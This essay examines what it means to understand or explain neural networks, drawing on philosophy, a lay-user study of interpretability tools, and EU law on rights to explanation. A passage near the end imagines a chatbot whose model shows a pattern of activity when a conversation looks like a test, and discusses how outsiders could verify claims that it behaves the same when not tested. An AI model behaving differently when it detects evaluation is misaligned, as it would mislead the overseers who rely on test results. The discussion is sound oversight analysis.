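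*Explanation for Whom?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes a developer and a regulator who carefully read the same chart of how much each input contributed to a decision. They can disagree about whether it explains anything because they have different questions. The developer might want to know whether the network relies on a faulty input, and the regulator whether it would have treated another applicant the same way. The usual measures of a good chart, such as faithfulness and stability, concern its relation to the model and take little account of those questions.

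The paper proposes a single record for all readers instead of a separate explanation for each. The record would give a marked answer to each legitimate question about a decision and leave any disagreements between the answers visible, a property the paper calls *hospitality*. A shared record would make it harder for a lender to tell applicants one story and regulators another, but it wouldn't by itself help a reader who lacks the background to follow the answer to his own question.

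### Networks that are already explainable

In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) disagree that explanation is relative to an audience. They argue that neural networks are in one sense already explainable, and that people who call them unexplainable have confused explanation with understanding.

Their argument relies on four standard philosophical accounts of explanation. On one of them, Hempel's, to explain something is to deduce it from laws and particular facts. Suppose a tiny network uses two measurements of an image to decide whether tissue is dense. It multiplies whiteness by 2, subtracts the texture score, and answers "dense" if the result is over 0.5. An image with a whiteness of 0.7 and a texture score of 0.5 gets 1.4 − 0.5 = 0.9, so the network calls it dense. This answer follows from the weights, the measurements and the rule, so on Hempel's account they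 explain it.

Erasmus and colleagues apply this to a real 18-layer network that assesses breast tissue and was trained on more than 41,000 mammograms. In a clinic, it agreed with experts 94% of the time on whether an image showed dense or non-dense tissue. In principle, someone could deduce the network's answer from all its weights and connections and the numbers in an image. The deduction would be far too long for anyone to follow, but it would have the same form as the one for the tiny network. Erasmus and colleagues conclude that making something more complex never makes it less explainable, although it can make the explanation much harder to understand. They argue that this is also true of explanations that describe causes, mechanisms or probabilities.

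Erasmus and colleagues accept that an enormous list of numbers can be an explanation, though this may seem odd. They think an explanation can be bad, unsatisfying or incomprehensible and still be an explanation. On this view, even a clerk who works through a network's arithmetic by hand would have one, and researchers who work on large networks already have explanations and are looking for better ones.

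Erasmus and colleagues use *interpretation* to mean turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. One way to do this is to explain fewer cases. If a network has learned to remove the minus sign from any number, its behaviour on positive numbers is simpler to describe, because it returns them unchanged. Another way is to approximate the network with something simpler, as the loan rule did. A third is to translate the explanation into an equivalent but more familiar form. Researchers did something like this for networks that multiply, when they listed the numbers in a different order and the circles became visible.

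Translating an explanation can preserve its content but leave people unable to understand it. Erasmus and colleagues point out that someone who understands a sentence in English may not understand the same sentence in another language. Many people find decision trees easy to read, and a tree can approximate a neural network as closely as anyone likes. In practice, though, a tree that closely matches a useful network tends to be very large, and most readers would understand it no better than the network.

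Erasmus and colleagues, like Tomsett and colleagues, distinguish an explanation from the understanding someone gains from it. Both groups allow that an explanation an engineer understands may mean nothing to a radiologist. They differ mainly in how they use the word "explainable". For Tomsett and colleagues, an explanation is information that a system provides about the cause of its output, so a system that provides little of this information isn't very explainable. Erasmus and colleagues would still call that system explainable, because someone could in principle deduce its output from its weights.

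Erasmus and colleagues' view of understanding matters more for the question about models. They write that you can explain things you don't understand but "cannot understand things you cannot explain", which sounds like the strict view that Hills defends. But they base this on the claim that understanding requires *having* an explanation, and cite Strevens among others in support. Strevens accepts that claim but denies that the person must be able to state the explanation. Erasmus and colleagues would need a further argument to show that understanding also requires being able to give the explanation. That argument would have to show that someone like the technician, who can't describe what her model mistakes for swimmers, lacks understanding.

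### What few people can follow, and what nobody can

Peter Lipton, Strevens and Hills would agree that the researcher who worked out the mammogram network understands it if she grasps a correct account of it and can give that account in her own words, even though the radiologist is confused by it. Anyone who denies this has to add a requirement that no other science meets. When Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, very few mathematicians could follow it, but nobody concluded that he didn't understand his own subject.

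The four-colour theorem is a harder comparison. It says that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that no two neighbouring regions share one. Erasmus and colleagues cite Georges Gonthier's computer-checked proof as a deduction too long or complicated for anyone to hold in mind. Mathematicians can follow its strategy, which reduces the problem to a long but finite list of cases, and they have excellent reasons to believe the result. But it is doubtful that anyone fully understands why four colours are always enough, so a shorter proof would be welcome.

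Some results about large networks may be more like the four-colour theorem than like Wiles's proof. A program might identify thousands of units that together produce a behaviour, and researchers might confirm that the behaviour stops when they switch those units off. Calling this a specialist result would be misleading if no researcher can follow how the units interact. Specialists would then have a reliable result but only a shallow understanding of it, as they would of an AlphaZero concept that no player could learn to recognise.

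### Whether a field understands what one researcher understands

Someone who knows nothing about nuclear fusion can honestly say that we understand why the Sun shines. She probably means that some people understand it and that she could find out from them. But philosophers have written much less about group understanding than about group knowledge. Federica Malfatti calls collective understanding a partly unexplored topic and names only Boyd, Delarivière and Hauswald as important exceptions.

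On the simplest view, a group understands something if most of its members do. By that standard the public understands almost no science, and interpretability researchers as a group may not understand most of their own field's results, since a person who studies chess programs may never have read about networks that do addition. *A conceptual defense for when groups should be regarded as epistemic agents* (2020) considers the alternative that a group itself can understand something, and discusses when we should credit understanding to the group rather than to its members.

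What a group knows can differ from what its members know. In an example from *Who Knows?*, an article published by the London School of Economics, every juror has good evidence that a defendant is guilty, but the evidence isn't available to them as a jury, so the jury doesn't know that he is guilty even though each juror does. The article also discusses research at CERN, the particle physics laboratory, where physicists, engineers and others divide a problem into tasks that suit their expertise. A team like that can establish a result even if no single member could check every part of it.

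Understanding is harder to divide in this way. Suppose Ana knows how the attention in a Pizza network finds the midpoint between two numbers, and Ben knows how the hidden layer doubles an angle, but neither has heard of the other's work. Between them they know every step, but neither sees how the midpoint leads to the answer, so neither meets Strevens's requirement that a person grasp how the facts in an explanation fit together. If Carla knows only roughly what each part of the network does but sees why the second part depends on the first part's output, she may understand the network better than either of them.

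Ana and Ben could also exchange notes. If someone asked what the network would do with only one circle left, Ana could work out where the midpoint lands, Ben could work out what follows, and they could send back the right answer. If they could do this for any question, the pair would have most of the abilities on Hills's list, and anyone who thinks understanding consists of such abilities could say that the pair understands the network. But a grasp of how things fit together seems to be a state of someone's mind, and it is unclear whose mind that would be if neither Ana nor Ben had this grasp. It seems clearer to say that together they can work out what the network will do, and that one of them will probably come to understand it if they keep exchanging notes.

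One way to decide whether a field shares a member's understanding is to ask what would happen if she retired. Suppose the mammogram researcher has never managed to put her account into words or teach it to anyone. She may still understand the network, but when she leaves, nobody at the hospital will. If she has taught five colleagues, the field will still understand it. If she has left only a correct written account that nobody has read, the field will have an explanation but won't understand the network until someone grasps it.

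It is much more reasonable to require a field to be able to communicate its understanding than to require this of a person. The field needn't do so in words, since a researcher could train her colleagues by showing them examples, as Schut and colleagues trained their chess players. Most members of the public will never train as interpretability researchers, but they can benefit from a researcher's understanding without having any of it, as they do from an engineer's understanding of bridges.

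### What a layperson gains from a specialist's report

The radiologist has heard the researcher's conclusion and believes it, which philosophers call learning by testimony. According to Malfatti, the standard view is that people can pass on knowledge this way, but that passing on understanding is very difficult or even impossible. She quotes Zagzebski, who thinks a good teacher can at most recreate the conditions that produce understanding and hope that the student acquires it. In *Understanding and Testimony*, Hazlett uses "pessimists" for people who deny that testimony can transmit understanding and "optimists" for their opponents.

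Malfatti's *Can Testimony Transmit Understanding?* (2020) discusses one argument for pessimism, which is that understanding takes more mental effort than knowledge. The radiologist can learn that the network is unreliable on certain images simply by believing the researcher, but to understand why, he has to think it through. Another argument, which comes up in Malfatti's *Do We Deserve Credit for Everything We Understand?*, is that other people can put us in a position to understand something, but understanding it is our own accomplishment. The woman who takes a physicist's word that Newton's laws entail Kepler's illustrates both arguments.

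These arguments seem right about difficult explanations and wrong about easy ones. Suppose the researcher tells the radiologist, "One clinic's scanner makes paler pictures, and the network treats pale areas as dense tissue". He knows what a pale picture looks like, so he can see why the label is wrong and work out that darkening the image should correct it. This takes so little thinking of his own that it would be pedantic to deny that he learned the explanation from her. If she had said that a combination of activity in the fourteenth layer suppresses a signal that later layers need, he could have repeated the sentence without understanding the network any better.

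The speaker doesn't always need to understand the explanation, either. A press officer who can't follow the second sentence could read it out at a conference, and an interpretability researcher in the audience might understand the mistake immediately. How much a person can gain from a report therefore depends less on whether the speaker understands it than on whether the explanation is correct and the hearer can already grasp its parts. Converting explanations, as Erasmus and colleagues recommend, can help laypeople for the same reason. "The pictures are paler" may simplify what the researcher found, but it lets the radiologist understand the mistake and not just believe that she does.

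A single report is less useful for understanding a model as a whole. Gordon, in *Social epistemology and the acquisition of understanding*, notes that philosophers writing about testimony have mostly ignored objectual understanding, which is the understanding of a whole subject or system. The radiologist who has learned about the pale pictures knows one reason the network makes one kind of mistake. To understand the network, he would have to know how it treats many other images and how these facts are connected. Once the researcher had taught him all that, he would be well on the way to becoming a specialist.

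A doctor who can't follow the explanation at all may still have gained something valuable. He knows that the network makes a certain mistake, that a competent person has studied it, and perhaps when to ignore the network's advice. A patient may reasonably want a doctor who knows these things, but the doctor's confidence doesn't show that he could answer a question the researcher hadn't prepared him for.

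### Non-experts with a research tool

Laypeople could also use the specialists' methods themselves, and researchers have recently tested how well they do. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, began with a workshop for 13 philosophy graduate students with no background in machine learning research. The students used the *logit lens*, a technique for looking at a language model's unfinished prediction. The model builds up its prediction of the next word, or piece of a word, over many layers. The logit lens converts the activity in an early or middle layer into the words the model would favour if it stopped there.

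One student wrote "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:" to see whether gender stereotypes would appear inside the model. Several layers ranked "steward" highly before the model settled on "co", presumably the beginning of "copilot". Nine of the ten students who finished found signs of potentially interesting behaviour in this way, but they had trouble turning a single observation into an experiment. The student who wrote the pilot prompt said they were not sure how to draw firm conclusions about general trends.

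Several students also couldn't judge the technique. Some had no opinion of it, and others said they trusted it because of their conversations with the people running the workshop, so they were relying on testimony even though the results were on their screens. Most said they understood more about how language models produce text, yet some became less confident that they could explain it, particularly those who had been most confident at the start. Lincroft and colleagues interpret this drop in confidence as the students estimating their own knowledge more accurately, which is plausible, since the same students were making competent observations.

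The researchers then built PatchLens, a website where people can use the logit lens and *activation patching* without programming. Activation patching copies some of a model's activity from one run into another. For example, a user can run a 70-billion-parameter model on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and on "The Colosseum is in the city of". Dragging the activity at one point in the twentieth layer from the first run to the second changes the second answer from Rome to Paris.

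This shows that the activity at that point was enough to change the answer. It doesn't show that the model stores the tower's location only there, or that the same point would matter for another pair of buildings. Part of a specialist's expertise is knowing these limits, so she would repeat the experiment at many layers and positions and with many pairs of sentences. If the answer hadn't changed, she would also have known how to look for the reason. Lincroft and colleagues warn that a beginner can't tell a failure that reveals something about the model from one caused by a badly chosen sentence or a broken tool.

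To evaluate the website, Lincroft and colleagues recruited 61 people with no formal background in AI. They randomly assigned 32 to PatchLens and 29 to Transformer Explainer, an established interactive guide to the parts of a language model. Afterward everyone answered 13 multiple-choice questions about how such models produce text:

| | PatchLens | Transformer Explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
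| Average self-rating out of 5 ("I could explain ...") | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| Wrote at least one prompt from scratch | 21 of 32 | 1 of 29 |
| Median mental effort, from 0 to 10 | 7 | 8 |

The difference of 1.22 questions was not statistically significant. The true difference could plausibly be anything from 2.78 questions in favour of Transformer Explainer to 0.34 in favour of PatchLens, and the study was only large enough to reliably detect a difference of about 2.2 or more. Lincroft and colleagues therefore call the comparison inconclusive, and say it doesn't show that the tools are equally good. Both groups scored much higher than the 3.25 expected from guessing, but nobody tested them beforehand, so it isn't clear how much they learned from either tool.

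One of the questions illustrates the difference between understanding an idea and knowing the words for it. All four answers mentioned the model's weights, a term that Transformer Explainer uses and the PatchLens lessons don't. A PatchLens user might have understood the idea but failed to recognise it in the answers. Without this question, the gap falls to 0.91 out of 12. The reverse problem also occurred. PatchLens users answered fewer questions correctly than the other group but rated their ability to explain the material slightly higher.

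The two groups differed most clearly in what they did. PatchLens users ran 211 different prompts of their own, compared with 27 in the Transformer Explainer group, and 26 of those 27 only added words to the example sentence. PatchLens users mostly borrowed the form of a question from the lessons and changed the content. After seeing a prompt that tested whether the model remembered a favourite colour from an earlier conversation, one user asked about a favourite kind of pet. Over a third of PatchLens users reported trouble with the controls, and one spent a long time dragging without being sure it had worked, while 45% of the Transformer Explainer group mentioned jargon or missing background knowledge.

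The study suggests that people without training can carry out a specialist's experiment on a large model. It doesn't show that they understand what they find, because the questions covered general facts about language models, not the results of anyone's experiment. To test that understanding, the researchers could have asked participants to predict what a new patch would do, or to say which of two conclusions a patch supported. The workshop gives some reason to expect that many would have struggled with the second task.

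### Results that nobody outside the field uses

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should judge interpretability work partly by whether it helps people decide or change something outside interpretability. Even at a 2025 workshop on this topic, 21.8% of the submitted papers had at least one reviewer who described the work as insufficiently actionable.

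One barrier to wider use of interpretability methods is technical complexity. Most methods require detailed knowledge of a model's internals and familiarity with specialised software, so outsiders rarely use them when something simpler is available. Even a correct finding can be expressed in terms that don't suit the person who needs it. A radiologist wants to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features, and a developer looking for a fault needs something more specific than "layers 7 and 9 interact together". PatchLens removes the need to program, but its users rated its usability below average, so some of the difficulty remained in the interface.

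A result can be useless to outsiders and still give the specialist a deep understanding of a model. The research on addition, for example, doesn't help anyone to add. People can also act on results they don't understand, as the radiologist does if he ignores the network's advice whenever the researcher tells him to. Orgad and colleagues don't claim otherwise, and they say that exploratory work has value. They also report a comparison in which rewording the instructions to a language model, or training it further, often changed its behaviour more effectively than interpretability methods did, so being able to control a model is evidently not the same as understanding it.

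Specialists have good reason to care about practical use because it tests their findings. If a researcher claims that certain units cause a fault and a developer repairs the fault by changing them, the finding is less likely to be an accident of the researcher's method. A result that nobody has used may be true, but it hasn't been tested in this way.

### Hard to follow and impossible to test

If only the specialists who produced a result can reproduce or test it, that is a reason to doubt that they understand their own model. The similar-sounding complaint that outsiders can't follow the result is not a reason for that doubt.

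Suppose researchers publish explanations of 100 mechanisms inside networks, and 70 of the explanations are correct. Nearly all of both the correct and the incorrect ones will baffle a layperson, so learning that laypeople can't follow an explanation leaves the chance that it is correct at about 70%. Suppose other specialists then try to reproduce each result, and succeed with 63 of the 70 correct explanations and 6 of the 30 incorrect ones. An explanation whose result they reproduce has a 63 in 69 chance of being correct, or about 91%, and one whose result they can't reproduce has a 7 in 31 chance, or about 23%.

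If nobody else can try, the chance stays at 70%, no matter how sure the authors are. They may well understand the mechanism, because understanding doesn't require anyone else's approval. But if their explanation is wrong, they don't understand it, and they have lost the best way to find out. Hardly anyone could follow Wiles's proof, but one of the mathematicians checking it found a serious gap, which Wiles repaired with Richard Taylor the following year.

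The account of the Pizza network as an area under a curve is hard to follow, but anyone with the right expertise can train such a network and measure the curve. Because Zhong and colleagues published their networks, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues could re-examine them and dispute part of the explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that interpretability researchers must share reproducible, quantitative results for others to assess, even though people with different aims will disagree about which results are convincing enough.

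An explanation can also be easy to follow but impossible to test. Suppose a company announces that a small group of units makes its chatbot refuse dangerous requests. Anyone can understand the claim. But most interpretability methods need direct access to a model's weights and activity, as Orgad and colleagues point out, and the companies that make the most powerful models often keep these private. Outsiders then couldn't switch the units off to see whether the chatbot still refuses. To make the claim testable, the company could let independent researchers examine the model, or at least ask them to choose the tests and publish the results regardless of the outcome.

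The checks don't have to rely on a stated explanation. Some results depend on skill, and an outsider who fails to reproduce one may not be skilled enough. The technician who can see what makes her model mistake buoys for swimmers could reasonably say this to a colleague who can't see it, but he can still test her on new photographs. If she refused the test and insisted that only people she had trained could judge whether she was right, her colleagues would have no reason to believe she had recognised anything in the network, and she would have little reason to believe it herself.

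## When an explanation is owed to people who are not specialists

The technician's colleagues can test her on new photographs, but an applicant whom a lender has refused credit using a model can't test the lender's experts this way. The applicant wants to know why she was refused and whether the decision was a mistake. The lender may owe her an explanation because she needs to know these things, even if its experts understand the model very well but can't put their understanding into words.

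People treat the duty to explain a human decision as separate from understanding it. A judge may have an excellent sense of when a witness is lying, but she still has to give reasons for her verdict, partly so that the losing side can appeal. If she finds the reasons hard to write, people don't usually conclude that she failed to understand the case.

A company could also meet the duty even if none of its staff understood the model. Suppose a program reruns the model on slightly altered copies of each refused application and then writes a letter, such as "We would have accepted you if you had not missed a payment". If the program works, the clerk who signs the letter gives the customer a true explanation without knowing how the model works. So people who agree with Peter Lipton or Strevens about understanding can still support a duty to explain, and such a duty is not evidence for Hills's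 view.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

The European Union's highest court, the Court of Justice, considered a duty of this kind in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified only as CK. The operator relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a company that rates people's credit, which found that she couldn't afford the contract.

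CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to tell her how it had reached its assessment. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Dun & Bradstreet went to court, arguing that it had already told her enough and that the rest was a trade secret. It had given her a score and said that certain social and demographic facts about her received "equal weighting". In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that this was not enough for her to understand the score. The city of Vienna then declined to enforce the ruling, saying that the company had met its obligation, although the company had told her nothing more.

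CK challenged the city's refusal in a Vienna court, which asked an expert what the company would have to disclose. The expert listed the personal data it had used (such as her date of birth, address and sex), the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the exact ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check this, he also wanted the company to provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

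The Vienna court had reason to want such a check. The information CK had received showed that her credit was very good, yet the assessment behind the refusal had found her unable to pay €10 a month. The court saw clear signs that the company's account did not match the facts. "Equal weighting" may have had little to do with the decision, even though it is easy to understand.

### What CK could demand

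The Court of Justice held that people in CK's position have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated decision-making works and of its result. The GDPR also lets people express their point of view about such a decision and contest it, and the Court reasoned that they can't do this properly without understanding the reasons for it. The company must therefore explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to CK's data.

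A company can't meet this requirement by "the mere communication of a complex mathematical formula", or by describing every step of the process in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The Court's position therefore conflicts with part of the expert's list. A formula could be a correct and complete explanation, in the sense Erasmus and colleagues use for neural networks, without being the explanation the company owes her.

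The Court reached this reading partly by comparing translations of the GDPR. The English text uses "meaningful", the Dutch and Portuguese use words for "useful", the Romanian uses one for "relevant", and the Spanish and Polish put more emphasis on the information's importance. The English and German words can mean either easy to understand or of some value. The Court treated these meanings as complementary. A formula would have value for CK only if she could follow it, while "equal weighting" was easy to follow but of little use to her.

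The Court also ruled that complicated calculations don't excuse a company from explaining them. A company can meet this duty even though a large enough network may have no short and true explanation, because the company chooses which model to use. If it can't explain a network's decisions about its customers, it can use a simpler model or have people decide.

The Court suggested a fairly undemanding way to meet the duty. It said the Vienna court could find it enough to tell CK how much a change in her data would have changed the result. The nurse who learned about the pneumonia model by moving sliders could give such an explanation, even though she doesn't know what happens inside the network. This is much less than Hills requires, since whoever gives the explanation needn't be able to draw conclusions about similar cases.

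The Vienna court had asked whether the information must be full enough for CK to verify that the decision was based on it. The Court of Justice replied that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure the company had actually applied, and of why its result differed from the one the company had given her, but it did not say that she must be able to verify the explanation herself. If a company believes that the information includes trade secrets or other people's personal data, it must give that information to the authority or court, which decides how much of it she may see. An Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake was therefore incompatible with the GDPR. The Court of Justice's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), notes that the Court interprets EU law but leaves the national court to settle the dispute.

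### A true explanation that doesn't help her object

An explanation in terms of changed data can be true and still leave out what the customer most needs to know. Suppose a lender (an invented one) accepts anyone who scores at least 62 points, and a woman scores 52. The lender reruns its model on altered copies of her application:

| Change to her application | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52 | Refused |
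| Two more years at her address | 57 | Refused |
| No missed payment | 60 | Refused |
| Both of these | 65 | Accepted |
| "Male" instead of "female" | 64 | Accepted |

The lender could write her a clear and truthful letter based on the first four rows. She would learn that she should pay her bills on time and stay where she is, and that doing only one of these wouldn't have been enough. But she wouldn't learn that the model would have accepted a man with the same record, which is her best reason to contest the decision.

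This letter wouldn't necessarily satisfy the Court, which also said that the customer must be able to understand which of her personal data the company used. If the letter mentioned her sex, she would know to ask about it. But by choosing which changes to report, a company also influences which objections its customers are likely to think of. To challenge the decision, a customer needs to know about the factors she can't change as well as the ones she could change to be accepted next time.

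### Article 86 of the AI Act

The judgment concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. The EU's AI Act adds a right that also covers decisions in which a person takes part. *Article 86*, as published by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, lets someone demand an explanation if an organisation made a decision about her based on a high-risk AI system's output. The decision must have legal effects or affect her to a similar degree, in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must be listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes systems that assess creditworthiness. The right doesn't cover the systems listed there for critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply.

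The organisation then owes her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. If a bank's loan officer reads a score and then decides for herself, the bank would have to explain how the score entered into her decision, but Article 86 doesn't expressly require it to explain how the model produced the score. BEUC, a European consumer organisation that campaigned for the right, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must let people effectively challenge the decision. It points out that people who don't know why a decision went against them can't tell whether it was fair. Article 86 applies only where no other EU law already provides the same right, so someone in CK's position would still rely on the GDPR.

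It is harder to say when Article 86 applies. The FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) notes that the 2026 amendments kept the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it seems to have applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in one of the postponed sections.

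The amended Act also has a transitional rule for high-risk systems already on the market or in service when the postponed sections start to apply. The Act covers the organisations that supply and use these systems only if the design changes significantly after that date, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Read literally, this means that a customer refused by a private bank this autumn can't yet rely on Article 86, and a customer refused in 2028 might not be able to either if the bank is still using the same unchanged system. A court might read the rule more generously, but until one does, the right that CK established under the GDPR is safer to rely on, provided that the decision was fully automated.

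### Safety claims that outsiders can't check

CK at least knew that the company's account didn't fit what had happened to her. People have much less information to judge by when a developer uses interpretability evidence to claim that a whole model is safe.

Suppose a developer announces that its chatbot's good behaviour in safety tests is not just a response to being tested. Its researchers have found a pattern of activity in the model that appears when a conversation looks like a test. They sent the model 1,000 dangerous requests, and it refused 990. When they suppressed the pattern, it refused 988 of the same requests. They conclude that the model will refuse such requests from real users too.

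Users of the chatbot can count its refusals, but they can't suppress the pattern themselves. They have to trust that the researchers suppressed it, that the pattern responds to tests rather than to, say, stilted wording, and that the model they studied is the one the developer released. They also have to trust that the researchers didn't try 20 such patterns and report only the one that made the least difference.

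An outside specialist with access to the weights could check much of this. For example, she could write stilted requests that don't look like tests and natural ones that do, and see which produce the pattern. To find out whether the researchers had left out unfavourable results, she would also need their records, because experiments on a model leave no trace in its weights.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed his company to letting third-party evaluators work inside it, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Such evaluators could check a claim like this one if the companies let them run their own experiments on a model's internals, see the failed experiments as well as the successful ones, and publish what they find. If they could only question the model and read the company's summary, they could check the claim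 hardly better than the model's users can.

Regulators can also require access to a system. The European Parliament and Council's amendments allow the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, to order companies under its supervision to provide access to their AI systems and explanations of them. The systems it supervises include those built into very large online platforms and search engines. The AI Office may appoint independent experts and auditors to help, and access lets them compare the explanation with the system. It can also fine a company that gives it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The public would still depend on what the AI Office and its experts reported, because the AI Office has to take account of companies' confidential information when it publishes its decisions.

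### Should institutions insist on statements?

Accountability is one reason to demand stated explanations. If an expert's judgment is tacit, the people it affects have no stated reasons to contest. An auditor can still compare the expert's past judgments with what happened later, but a good record is not much help to someone who thinks the expert misjudged their case.

Suppose an experienced credit analyst rejects 10,000 applicants by intuition, and an audit shows that she was right about 97% of them. The other 300 should have been accepted, but none of them can use the audit to prove it, since the figure is the same for everybody. If the analyst had written "missed a payment in March", an applicant who had paid in March could send the receipt. The stated reason is useful to applicants because they can show that it is false if it is. The analyst may well have understood most of the 10,000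 cases, but her employer would still be wrong to offer her intuition as its only answer.

The drawback of demanding simple statements is that they may be wrong. Customers, journalists and judges can easily tell whether an explanation is clear, but often not whether it is correct. A company that wants to avoid complaints therefore has some reason to prefer a simple account to an accurate one with exceptions. Surrogates can mislead in this way, as the loan officer's rule misled the decorator. An honest specialist who states the exceptions may also look worse than a careless one who leaves them out.

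The Court's requirement that the explanation describe what the company actually applied is a partial answer, because it rules out a clear but false account. Clarity and accuracy are easier to combine when the explanation concerns only one decision, because it doesn't have to describe how the lender treats anyone else. "We would have accepted you if you had not missed that payment" is short, and an inspector can check it by changing one entry and running the model again.

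A claim that a chatbot is safe covers conversations that haven't happened yet, so rerunning a single test couldn't confirm it. A short public summary of the evidence will almost certainly leave out conditions that matter, such as which languages the researchers tested. Regulators could still ask for one, since the public has an interest in knowing what the developer claims. But they should also require the developer to give outside specialists the full evidence and enough access to test it, and to let them publish their disagreements alongside the summary. Most readers couldn't follow the specialists' tests, but they would at least know whether anyone independent had tried to prove the developer wrong.
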